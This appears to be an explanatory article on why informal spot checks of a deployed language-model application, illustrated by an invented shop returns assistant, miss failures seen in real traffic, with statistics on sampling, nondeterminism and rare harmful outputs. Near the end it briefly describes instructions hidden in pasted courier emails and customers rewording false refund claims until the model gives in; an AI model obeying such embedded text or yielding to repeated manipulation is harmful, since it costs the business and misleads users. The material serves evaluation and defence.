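# Spot-checking prompts versus real use: how to evaluate a deployed language-model application

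## Spot checks and the applications they are used on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies usually add their own instructions, documents and software to the model before offering it to customers as a product, such as a chatbot that answers questions about an insurance policy or a tool that writes up a doctor's notes. Such a product is a language-model application, or application for short.

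Very often, the person deciding whether an application works well enough to launch types in some prompts, reads the answers, likes them and approves the launch. This is a spot check, which practitioners call a "vibe check". Real users then write prompts that nobody on the team thought of, and some of them get kinds of bad answers that did not appear in the check.

### What an application consists of

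The parts are easier to see in an invented example, a returns assistant for an online shop. Customers open a chat window on the shop's site and ask to send something back. The shop rents the underlying model from an AI company. With every customer message, the shop's software sends the model the conversation so far, a page of instructions (be polite, accept returns within 30 days of delivery, never promise a refund on final-sale items) and a few passages retrieved from the shop's help pages. The model can also call tools, small programs that look up an order, create a return label, issue a refund or pass the customer to a human colleague. The chat window is also part of the application, since its design determines what customers can type or attach and what they see.

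*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop where an agent (a model that acts through tools) serves customers under a written policy. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the shop has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's data. The 115 tasks include returns, exchanges and cancellations.

Teams often change the model less than any other part of their application. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use and surveyed the people behind 86 such systems. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without training it further. Such applications therefore differ mostly in the text and software around the model.

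This is also why one model behaves differently in different applications. Its output depends on all the text it receives, and the customer's message may be a small part of that. If a customer types "Can I still send this back?" into a general chatbot, it gives some advice on consumer rights or asks what "this" is. In the returns assistant, the model also receives an order record and the 30-day rule, and the right response may be a return label. If the shop shortens the period to 14 days, the right response changes even though the model stays the same. Changing only the model is also risky. Teams write their instructions to suit how a particular model behaves, and Pan and colleagues found that a newer one can break a working application, so some teams keep old models running alongside the new.

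### Why the answers vary from run to run

The same message can get a different answer each time it is sent, even if no part of the application changes. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should remove the randomness.

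In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. He attributes this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can alter the last few, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it is processing together. Other users' requests can therefore shift the model's probabilities very slightly, which is enough to change the token it picks when two are nearly tied. The rest of the answer then follows from that token. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the arithmetic was rewritten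 so that its order no longer depended on server load, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generation was slower.

Outputs vary much more at ordinary temperature settings. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the small model gpt-4o-mini was given identical prompts repeatedly, about 24% of runs produced distinct outputs at temperature 0, and almost all did at 0.7. Developers can't always lower the temperature, since some models, such as GPT-5, don't let them set it.

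Outputs can differ in wording without differing in quality. But quality can also vary on individual items between runs, even when the average stays steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid test cases changed between runs.

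When an application acts on orders and money, the customer gets those individual results. Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and counted how often the agent succeeded every time. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved fewer than half the tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the retail-shop tasks on all eight attempts. Models have improved greatly since, but in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them on two benchmarks and found that reliability had risen much less than accuracy. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is $(2p-1)^2$ for a task on which the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64.

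### A typical spot check

In a spot check, people try a few prompts of their own choosing and judge the answers by reading them. For the returns assistant, the product manager, a developer and the head of customer support might test the finished chat window together. They start with "I'd like to return the blue jacket from order 4417, it's too small." The assistant finds the order, confirms that it falls within 30 days and offers a label. Somebody tries a return that is two months late, and the assistant politely refuses. Somebody else is rude to it, then asks for a refund on a final-sale item, then asks about the weather to see whether it stays on the subject. One reply is rather long, so the developer adds an instruction to be brief, tries again and gets a better reply. After 20 prompts, every answer has read well, and the team launches the assistant.

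The same three people chose the inputs, set the standard and judged the answers. They ran each prompt once. They also changed the instructions partway through without rerunning the earlier prompts, so some of the 20 good answers came from an earlier version of the application.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, give the fullest account of how companies carry out such checks. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, in sectors from healthcare to car voice systems. Twelve described starting with vibe checks, but only three of the twelve could explain what they did with any clarity; others spoke of a "gut feeling". The designer of a creative-writing assistant was unusually methodical. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether the results sounded like a real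 person, and recorded scores out of ten in a very large spreadsheet, but still described the outcome as based on vibes. A data scientist who builds tools for law enforcement used his check to work out what to look for, then generated a larger, structured set of responses for users to rate.

Ordinary users do something similar when they choose between models. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as tailoring both the prompts and the criteria for judging the answers. This suits somebody choosing a tool for their own work, because the tester is also the user, but the returns team is choosing for strangers.

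### Other kinds of test

Several other activities go under the name of evaluation, and they answer different questions.

- A model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, shared across the industry, that compares general-purpose models with one another. It involves no particular application.
- A product test runs a stored case through the whole application and checks the result against a stated requirement. For an agent that cancels orders, the guide *AI Evals*, which Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar wrote from the questions of engineers and product managers they had taught, suggests checking that the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before announcing it.
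- Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make the application fail or cause harm. The tester is trying to break it, where a spot checker is mostly trying to see it work.
- Live monitoring measures what happens in real conversations after launch.

A spot check is done at the product level, since the team tries the assembled application. Nobody can repeat it, because the team hasn't stored the cases or stated the requirements.

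### How common spot checks are

The 12 of 19 interviewees in the study by van der Maden and colleagues show that the practice is ordinary, but not how common it is, because the researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and aimed for a varied sample.

In a larger study at Microsoft, *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people on product teams and then emailed a survey to 12,878. They received 332 responses, a rate below 3%, and 182 of those were to the part about language models. The study's often-quoted figure of 76.6% is the share of survey respondents who reported spending any manual effort on testing. Van der Maden and colleagues wrongly cite it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, but it does not measure how much working time the testing took. Perhaps more revealing is that 36.3% of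 respondents recognised the complaint that teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or apply them inconsistently.

The survey by Pan and colleagues supports this. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question on methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (they could choose several). Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no curated set of tasks with expected results. But human checking here includes an engineer approving every action the agent proposes, which is a far stronger safeguard than a spot check. In a survey of 51 volunteers by Itzhak and colleagues, 82% said they had vibe-tested models when comparing them.

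So checking answers by hand is very common, and many teams have little other systematic evaluation. None of these figures measures how many applications were released after only a spot check.

### Why teams work this way

The obvious reason to spot-check is speed. Rewording an instruction takes a minute, and reading the next answer is the quickest way to see what the change did. Nahar and colleagues found that some teams skipped automation to move fast and ran into the drawbacks later. Building a proper test set is slower, and two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed months to collect and label data.

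There is also usually no reference answer to test against. An ordinary software test compares the output with the one correct value, but a polite refusal of a late return has thousands of acceptable wordings. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives the example of an imaginary tool that writes company mottos and picks colour palettes. The designer likes what she sees, but internal testers report broken palettes, and someone reports a toxic output that nobody can reproduce. Because there is no correct motto to compare against and every run produces a different one, the team may conclude that testing is impossible. Before they can test, real teams must also decide what counts as a failure, and one person Nahar and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft called "What is a bug?" the hardest question to answer.

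Public benchmarks don't fill this gap. Some of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used leaderboards to shortlist models, but none ran the large benchmark suites on their product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for that. A high score on graduate-level science questions is little help in predicting whether an assistant will refund the right item. The way people phrase a request can even reverse a ranking. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding problems to suit a beginner and had language models judge the answers from a beginner's point of view. When they compared GPT-5.1 with the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, one model's share of wins rose from 3% to 77%. When they reworded the problems without tailoring them to a beginner, its share was only 6%.

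Researchers disagree about manual testing. Nahar and colleagues treat it as a burden that better tools should lighten. Van der Maden and colleagues respond that informal reading is necessary for systems with no fixed right answer, and that teams need help doing it more systematically. They have a point, because people often find out what they want from an application only once they see it get something wrong, and hands-on testers have at least once been right about a model update when the metrics were wrong. These are reasons to read outputs to learn what to measure, but 20 good answers are not evidence of how the application will handle messages that nobody tested. *AI Evals* recommends spending half an hour on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, which is about the size of a spot check, but as the start of a search for failures, ideally in real conversations.

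### The returns assistant after launch

The shop's assistant now handles 50,000 conversations a month, which make up its traffic. The 20 prompts are very few by comparison, and a clean result on them is compatible with many failures. Each conversation leaves a trace, the complete record of its messages, retrieved documents and tool calls. Suppose the head of support reads some traces and sees the assistant announcing refunds before the refund tool has confirmed them. This becomes a failure type once she has defined it precisely enough for two people to count the same cases. Its failure rate is the share of conversations that show it.

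Nobody can read 50,000 conversations a month, so the team counts failures with a grader, which is a code rule or a language model that labels an answer as pass or fail for one failure type. The failures may be concentrated in one input group, a set of similar messages such as requests without an order number or messages in Spanish. After a repair, the team keeps the failed cases in a regression set and reruns them after every later change to see whether the fault returns.

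A new version needs testing before it reaches all customers. The team can have the new version talk to a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a customer. The team can also use replay, in which the new version receives the opening of past real conversations and the team examines its next answer. In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users and widens access only if the measurements stay acceptable. Every team that Nahar and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft released in stages, and one learned from its earliest group of users that the new feature "was pretty buggy".

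## What a clean spot check proves

The returns team launched its assistant after 20 good answers. To work out how much those answers prove, we can assume in the team's favour that it drew its 20 prompts at random from the messages customers would later send, and that it would have recognised any bad answer.

### Zero failures in a random sample

Let $p$ be the assistant's true failure rate, counting failures of every type. A randomly drawn conversation goes well with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent ones all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, the chance of 20 clean conversations is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. A fault that affects 1% of conversations therefore has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 20.

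The same expression also gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Set the probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials this comes to 13.9%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of 20 clean answers would be less than 5%, so 13.9% is the 95% upper confidence bound. For larger samples the bound is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975.

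| Random trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a 1% fault appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | almost 100% |

A shop that could accept one failure in a hundred conversations would thus need about 300 random trials without a failure to claim that it had reached that level. The bound also applies within subgroups but is much weaker there. If two of the 20 prompts were in Spanish and both went well, the failure rate for Spanish speakers could still be as high as 78%.

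*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact formula to bound how often software that detects machine-written text wrongly flags human writing. The formula requires the tester to fix the number of trials beforehand and the trials to be independent, which they may not be if they share an author. The returns team met neither condition, because three people wrote all the prompts and stopped when they felt satisfied. Stopping that way can make nearly any application look good. An application that fails 10% of the time will get through about one in eight runs of 20 prompts without a failure, so a team that keeps tinkering and retrying will eventually get a clean run.

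The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams calculated bounds this way from proper random samples, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their true failure rate. It doesn't mean that the failure rate here has a 95% probability of lying below 13.9%.

### Prompts that the team chose itself

Even a bound of 13.9% is more than the returns team can claim, because its prompts were not a random draw from traffic. To see what that does to the result, divide the traffic into input groups. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of conversations and fails at rate $p_k$, the overall failure rate is

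$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this weighted sum, written with success rates, to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They take it from software reliability engineering, where the set of shares is called an operational profile. The same software can be reliable for one set of users and unreliable for another, so they argue that a benchmark cannot measure reliability when its questions are distributed differently from what users send.

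Suppose the returns assistant's traffic looks like this (the figures are invented):

| Input group | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Conversations a month | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 70% | 1% | 35,000 | 350 |
| Incomplete or mixed requests | 20% | 8% | 10,000 | 800 |
| Inputs nobody foresaw | 10% | 25% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| All traffic | 100% | 4.8% | 50,000 | 2,400 |

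A plain request names the order and the problem. An incomplete one might read "doesn't fit, what now", and in a mixed one the customer might ask in a single sentence to return a jacket and change the delivery address for some shoes. The third group contains requests the team didn't think of, such as those from a customer who pastes in a courier's entire email, or one returning a present who never had an order number.

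All 20 of the team's prompts were plain requests. Even the awkward ones, about the late return and the final-sale item, were complete and clearly worded, and the team already knew the right answers. There is an 82% chance that 20 plain prompts all pass. The check will therefore most likely give a perfect score to an application that fails 2,400 customers a month, and 2,050 of those failures are in groups the check didn't cover.

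More prompts of the same kind would hardly help. The team would need 299 plain prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and that failure would come from the group the assistant already handles best. With conversations drawn at random from traffic, 61 would be enough. A small random sample could still miss the failures, since 20 random conversations would all go well 37% of the time.

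If the 20 prompts were at least a fair sample of plain requests, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that group is below 13.9%. The check puts no limit on the failure rate for the other two groups, which could be as high as 100%, so the only safe bound on the overall rate is $0.7 \times 13.9\% + 0.3 \times 100\%$, or about 40%. Nobody expects the assistant to be that bad, but that expectation comes from the team's general confidence in the model, not from the 20 answers.

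The overall failure rate also changes when the mix of requests changes. After Christmas, many people return presents without an order number. If incomplete requests rise to 35% of conversations and plain ones fall to 55%, the failure rate rises from 4.8% to 5.85%, even though the application hasn't changed.

A team can estimate the shares from a log of real messages and weight its test cases accordingly. Before launch it has to guess them, though a rough guess may do. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that reads chemical hazard statements from official web pages, and assumed that 20% of its inputs would be simpler ones. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range of their estimated failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty still came from the test results. Similarly, the returns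 team's biggest gap is the missing failure rates for two of its three groups.

The weighted sum is a simplification too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to tasks that begin in a fresh session, and exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. In the shop, an outage of the refund tool would spoil hundreds of conversations in one afternoon. The average rate could still be right over a year, but a sample taken on a day without an outage would miss the problem.

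### One run per prompt

Running each prompt once, as the returns team did, would be fine in a random sample of traffic, because each trial samples both a customer's message and one of the assistant's possible answers. But the team concluded from a single polite refusal that the assistant handled late returns properly.

Suppose the assistant wrongly accepts a late return in one run out of five. A single try looks fine 80% of the time, and three tries all look fine 51% of the time. The team would need 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If the team does see the wrong answer, rewords an instruction and tries again, the second answer will be right 80% of the time even if the new wording has no effect. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how this inconsistency makes tests of an agent's output pass and fail unpredictably, and how failures in live use are hard to trace because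 they come and go.

Variation on this scale is common with agents. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planning and optimisation tasks. Of the 32 easy tasks, the agent solved 18 at least once but only seven all three times, so on 11 tasks the result of a spot check would depend on which run was checked. The strongest current models vary too, at least on difficult work. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild a circuit from experiments on its pins. Two runs of the same task differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. When the agents had guidance about the circuit's function, the average differences were 11.0 and 7.1 points.

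Spot checks are least reliable for comparing versions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that single-run evaluations ranked models wrongly 29.3% of the time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that a plain web agent can beat an enhanced one in one run and lose to it in the next. A developer who compares two sets of instructions by reading one answer from each has even weaker evidence.

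In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) put about 90 safety-related prompts to four models at temperature 0, first three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, the share of prompts without a single failure was lower after 100 runs. This is partly because more runs give each prompt more chances to fail, but it shows that three clean runs had not established whether a prompt could fail. His estimates became fairly stable after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. This small study was done by an independent researcher, and its figures depend heavily on the definition of failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma 3N would produce about 5,400 failures per 100,000 requests. The figure rises to about 19,500 if incoherent answers and answers to requests it should have refused are also counted.

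In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when sampled once per question at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per question at temperature 1. The second figure may be too high because a language model judged the answers, and over 10,000 attempts even a very rare misjudgement could add a question to the count. The change of temperature also accounts for some of the difference. Still, the rise appeared in all five models.

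Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would answer harmfully about once in 5,000 attempts, but 45% of the time for the worst of 25 paraphrases. A tester who runs one wording thousands of times may therefore learn very little about how the model will respond when a customer words the question differently.

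Repeating 20 prompts ten times each doesn't produce 200 independent trials. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models on nine chemical substances, running each substance ten times per model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 of its 90 runs, all ten on each of three substances, so the repeats added nothing to what the first run had shown. GPT-5-mini never failed. The upper end of the researchers' estimate of its failure rate was 3.6% when they treated each run as a separate trial, but 33.5% when they counted each substance as one trial. To estimate the overall failure rate, a team should generally test new messages, and use repeats to find out whether one particular case is safe.

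### Wrong answers that read well

The calculations so far assume that the team recognises every failure it sees, but a language model's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones. "Your refund of £45 is on its way" reads the same whether or not the refund tool worked. Somebody has to open the trace or check the payment system to tell the difference.

The hazard pipeline shows how this can happen. Every wrong answer from Qwen2.5-VL-3B was a list missing one hazard statement. A list of three warnings looks as complete as the correct list of four, but Tunctürk and colleagues caught the omissions because they compared every list with the official record. Gemini-2.5-Flash's wrong answers contained no hazard statements, which a casual reader would have been much more likely to notice.

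If readers notice only a share $d$ of the failures, the rate they observe is $d \times p$. Suppose the returns team notices half (an invented figure, since nobody has measured it for this team). A clean check of 20 random conversations then puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at 27.8% instead of 13.9%, and the chance of a clean check when the true rate is 4.8% rises from 37% to 62%. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises reviewers who read a claim that no harm occurred to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For the returns assistant, a thorough look includes checking each order and payment after the conversation.

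### Rare failures at scale

Suppose the assistant shows one customer another customer's address in one conversation out of 10,000. Twenty random trials would have a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. With 50,000 conversations a month, the shop should expect five such incidents a month, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9999^{50{,}000}$, or 99.3%. A fault ten times rarer would probably not occur in any given month, but it would have a 99.8% chance of occurring at least once in a year.

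Brute-force testing for such faults soon becomes impractical. By the rule of three, a team would need about 300,000 clean random trials to show that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They start with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to that exact query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may get 100 harmless answers and still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. Much of the risk after launch comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability tends to rise as users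 send more queries.

The forecast works by extending this pattern. The researchers estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000. They convert each one to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, and keep the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs and lows, predicts that under fairly general conditions these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The highest score in the set stands for roughly the top 0.1% of queries. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast for the worst query among 100,000. From the measured and forecast probabilities the researchers can then work out the chance that at least one of $n$ queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

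$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then put them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method still did better than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimating the risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the simpler method.

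These results help decide whether a danger is remote or close, but they are much too coarse to support a promise about the number of incidents. The experiments also covered deployments no more than 1,000 times the size of the test. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues criticise this as a handcrafted substitute for the real risk. They propose steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sampling from that copy, and correcting for how much likelier each answer is from the copy than from the original. Their estimates match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the technique requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026)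 avoids the altered copy by repeatedly shifting effort to half-written answers that seem to be heading for the rare outcome, but it also relies on the model's internal signals to choose them.

A more basic problem for the returns team is that the forecast depends on the test queries and the later traffic coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest taking the test queries from past use or a small trial release. If the team extrapolated from its own 20 prompts, it could at best forecast how the assistant would handle thousands more prompts written by the same three people.

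### What a spot check can establish

The team learns far more from a failure than from a pass. If the assistant promises a refund on a final-sale item, the fault exists, regardless of who wrote the prompt or why. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. Even in a random sample, one failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 25%. The team should save the trace immediately, since the same prompt may well produce a good answer next time.

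Spot checks are also good at exposing gross faults. If a fault affects a fifth of the kind of conversation under test, 20 tries have a 99% chance of showing it at least once. If it affects half of them, the chance of missing it in 20 tries is about one in a million. If the shop has connected the wrong help pages or forgotten to give the assistant permission to look up orders, the first two or three prompts will probably reveal it. Finding such faults takes a few minutes, and a team should fix them before building a large test set.

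A good answer also proves that the application can give one. That matters early in a project, when the team doesn't know whether the model can follow the returns policy at all. Later, a perfect score mostly suggests that the prompts were too easy. Husain and Shankar warn in *AI Evals* that a team passing 100% of its tests is probably not challenging its application enough, and that a 70% pass rate may indicate a more meaningful test. If the returns team adds a 21st prompt, the most useful one would be a prompt that somebody expects the application to fail.

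## How real users differ from people writing test prompts

The three people who tested the returns assistant knew the policy, had a valid order number and knew what a good answer would look like. A customer may have none of these advantages. She also wants her money back and has no interest in writing a message that is easy to judge.

Some of the most direct measurements come from medicine, where a panel of doctors can establish the right answer in advance. Like the shop's customer, a patient typing symptoms into a chat window must supply the relevant facts without knowing which ones are relevant.

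### Missing and mistaken information

A customer who writes "doesn't fit, what now" has left out the order, the item and the delivery date. The assistant could ask for them, or it could guess and recite the general policy. The customer may not know that some facts matter, such as the jacket being a final-sale item.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a description a clinician could use the "preformulation gap". They object that most medical tests of language models begin after this gap has been closed, because whoever wrote the test case has already picked out the symptoms that matter. They instead wrote four conversations that open with vague messages. One patient starts with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and, over the next three messages, mentions thirst, then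 a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, then strange breathing and a plan to go to sleep. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The other three patients have, respectively, upper abdominal pain, chest pain and a swollen calf that might indicate a blood clot.

In July 2026 the researchers sent each script once to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In nine of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, but several of those also gave advice, so a patient could read the advice and leave without answering. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. The problem was most visible when the opening message sounded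 harmless. The models did better with "chest hurt", where all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

Hua and colleagues then repeated the conversations with a short instruction to ask before advising, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. With the instruction, no first reply gave home-care advice before asking questions, and ten of the 12 conversations included a summary, up from none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about other medical conditions at the start. In a further test, a language model played the patient and revealed medical facts only when asked. Before the scripted hint about insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. A team spot-checking the instruction would see the assistant asking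 sensible questions first and would probably consider the problem solved.

Four hand-picked cases with one run each can't show how often any of this happens, and the researchers judged the transcripts themselves. They found that all three models recognised the danger once the patient had mentioned the skipped insulin or the swollen calf. The models had the medical knowledge but didn't reliably get the facts they needed to apply it.

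Customers also get things wrong. "I've got 60 days to send it back, right?" is an unlikely test prompt, since everyone on the team knows the limit is 30. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects more than 1,100 real patient questions from Reddit in which a clinician's reply corrected a false or unsafe assumption. Language models were poor at making such corrections, even after the researchers tried some remedies. The collection can't show whether models also wrongly correct patients who are right. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations in large chatbot logs, describes users leaving out context and asking leading questions, which can get a model to agree with them.

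### Wording, languages and pasted text

A tester usually puts one request in each prompt, which makes the answer easy to judge. A customer may ask about a jacket and some shoes in one sentence, and the assistant may create a return label for the jacket and ignore the shoes. In a mild example from the scripts of Hua and colleagues, the patient with the swollen calf describes her pain and says in the same message that she will massage the leg and go to work. Without the special instruction, the models corrected explicit unsafe plans like this one in eight of nine cases.

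The ninth patient, the man with abdominal pain, wrote "im foing to drink and sleep". One model took this to mean water and replied that small sips were a good idea, though it did warn him against sleeping it off. The misreading came from the word "drink", while the typing error seems to have done no harm. A tester who had written "drink alcohol" would have missed the problem. Dialect can cause similar confusion. An American who wants to return "pants" means trousers, but in Britain the word means underwear, which the shop may not take back.

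Questions in other languages affect other parts of the application as well as the model. The shop's help pages are in English, so a question in Spanish might bring up the wrong passage even if the model's Spanish is excellent. The medical findings are little help here because Hua and colleagues wrote their scripts in English and *What's Up, Doc?* covers only English conversations, so the shop would have to test in the languages its customers use.

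Customers also paste whole documents. A courier's email may contain a dispatch date, a delivery date, a parcel number and an order number. The 30-day limit runs from delivery, so an assistant that counts from the dispatch date will refuse some valid returns. The email may also contain instructions to its reader, such as "Reply YES to accept the replacement", which the model receives in the same text as the customer's own words.

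### Conversations that unfold over several turns

Customers often explain what they want over several messages. One might write "I want to send something back", then "it was a present", then "actually there are two things, from different orders". A tester who puts the same facts in one message has not tested this conversation.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received everything at once. Models that went wrong early in the conversation tended not to recover.

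Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, explain that this happens because a model that lacks a fact often makes an assumption, answers anyway, and then treats the assumption as settled. The returns assistant might assume that the customer bought the jacket and offer a refund to her card. When she says it was a present, the earlier offer is still in the text the model receives. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them.

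The loss also varies from run to run. According to a summary on the blog finisky, *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, the models' aptitude fell by only about 15%, while their unreliability rose by 112%. If so, one good run is even weaker evidence for a long conversation than for a single prompt.

The models that Laban and colleagues tested included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which newer models have since replaced. Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in five small open models, whose performance fell by at least 31%. They then trained each model to ask for missing details and to give the same answers in conversation as it gave when it had all the facts in one message. On mathematics problems, this restored performance in conversation to 92–100% of the single-message level. A different training method, in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026), raised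 performance from 62.6% to 75.1%. Training can therefore correct the weakness at least partly, but results from small models don't show how much of it remains in the leading models of 2026. The experiments also used only pieces of a single well-formed task, whereas a real customer may change her mind halfway through.

### Other purposes, strong feelings and bad intentions

The shop built its assistant for returns, but customers can type anything into it. A customer might write, "The jacket gave me a rash and my lips feel swollen, can I still return it?", which is a return request and possibly an allergic emergency. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that up to one in five queries to conversational AI relate to medical knowledge, and that over a quarter of the conversations seeking personal guidance on one platform were about health and wellness. A clothes shop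 will see far fewer, but Hua and colleagues point out that wellness apps receive medical concerns even when they aren't marketed as medical tools.

Some customers are upset. One might write, "My husband ordered this the week before he died and I can't find the order number." If the jacket arrived 34 days ago, a polite refusal follows the policy exactly and would have passed the team's test of a late return, but the head of support might well have told a human colleague to make an exception. *What's Up, Doc?* also finds emotional behaviour in real health conversations, and treats it as one of the things current chatbots handle badly.

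Hostile users differ from testers mainly in persistence. The returns team tried to get a refund on a final-sale item and stopped when the assistant refused. A customer who wants free clothes can reword the claim and try again. If a false story succeeds in one attempt out of 20, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting a refund. He can then reuse the wording that worked or post it online, so the average failure rate across ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how much he could cost the shop.

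### An experiment with 1,298 people

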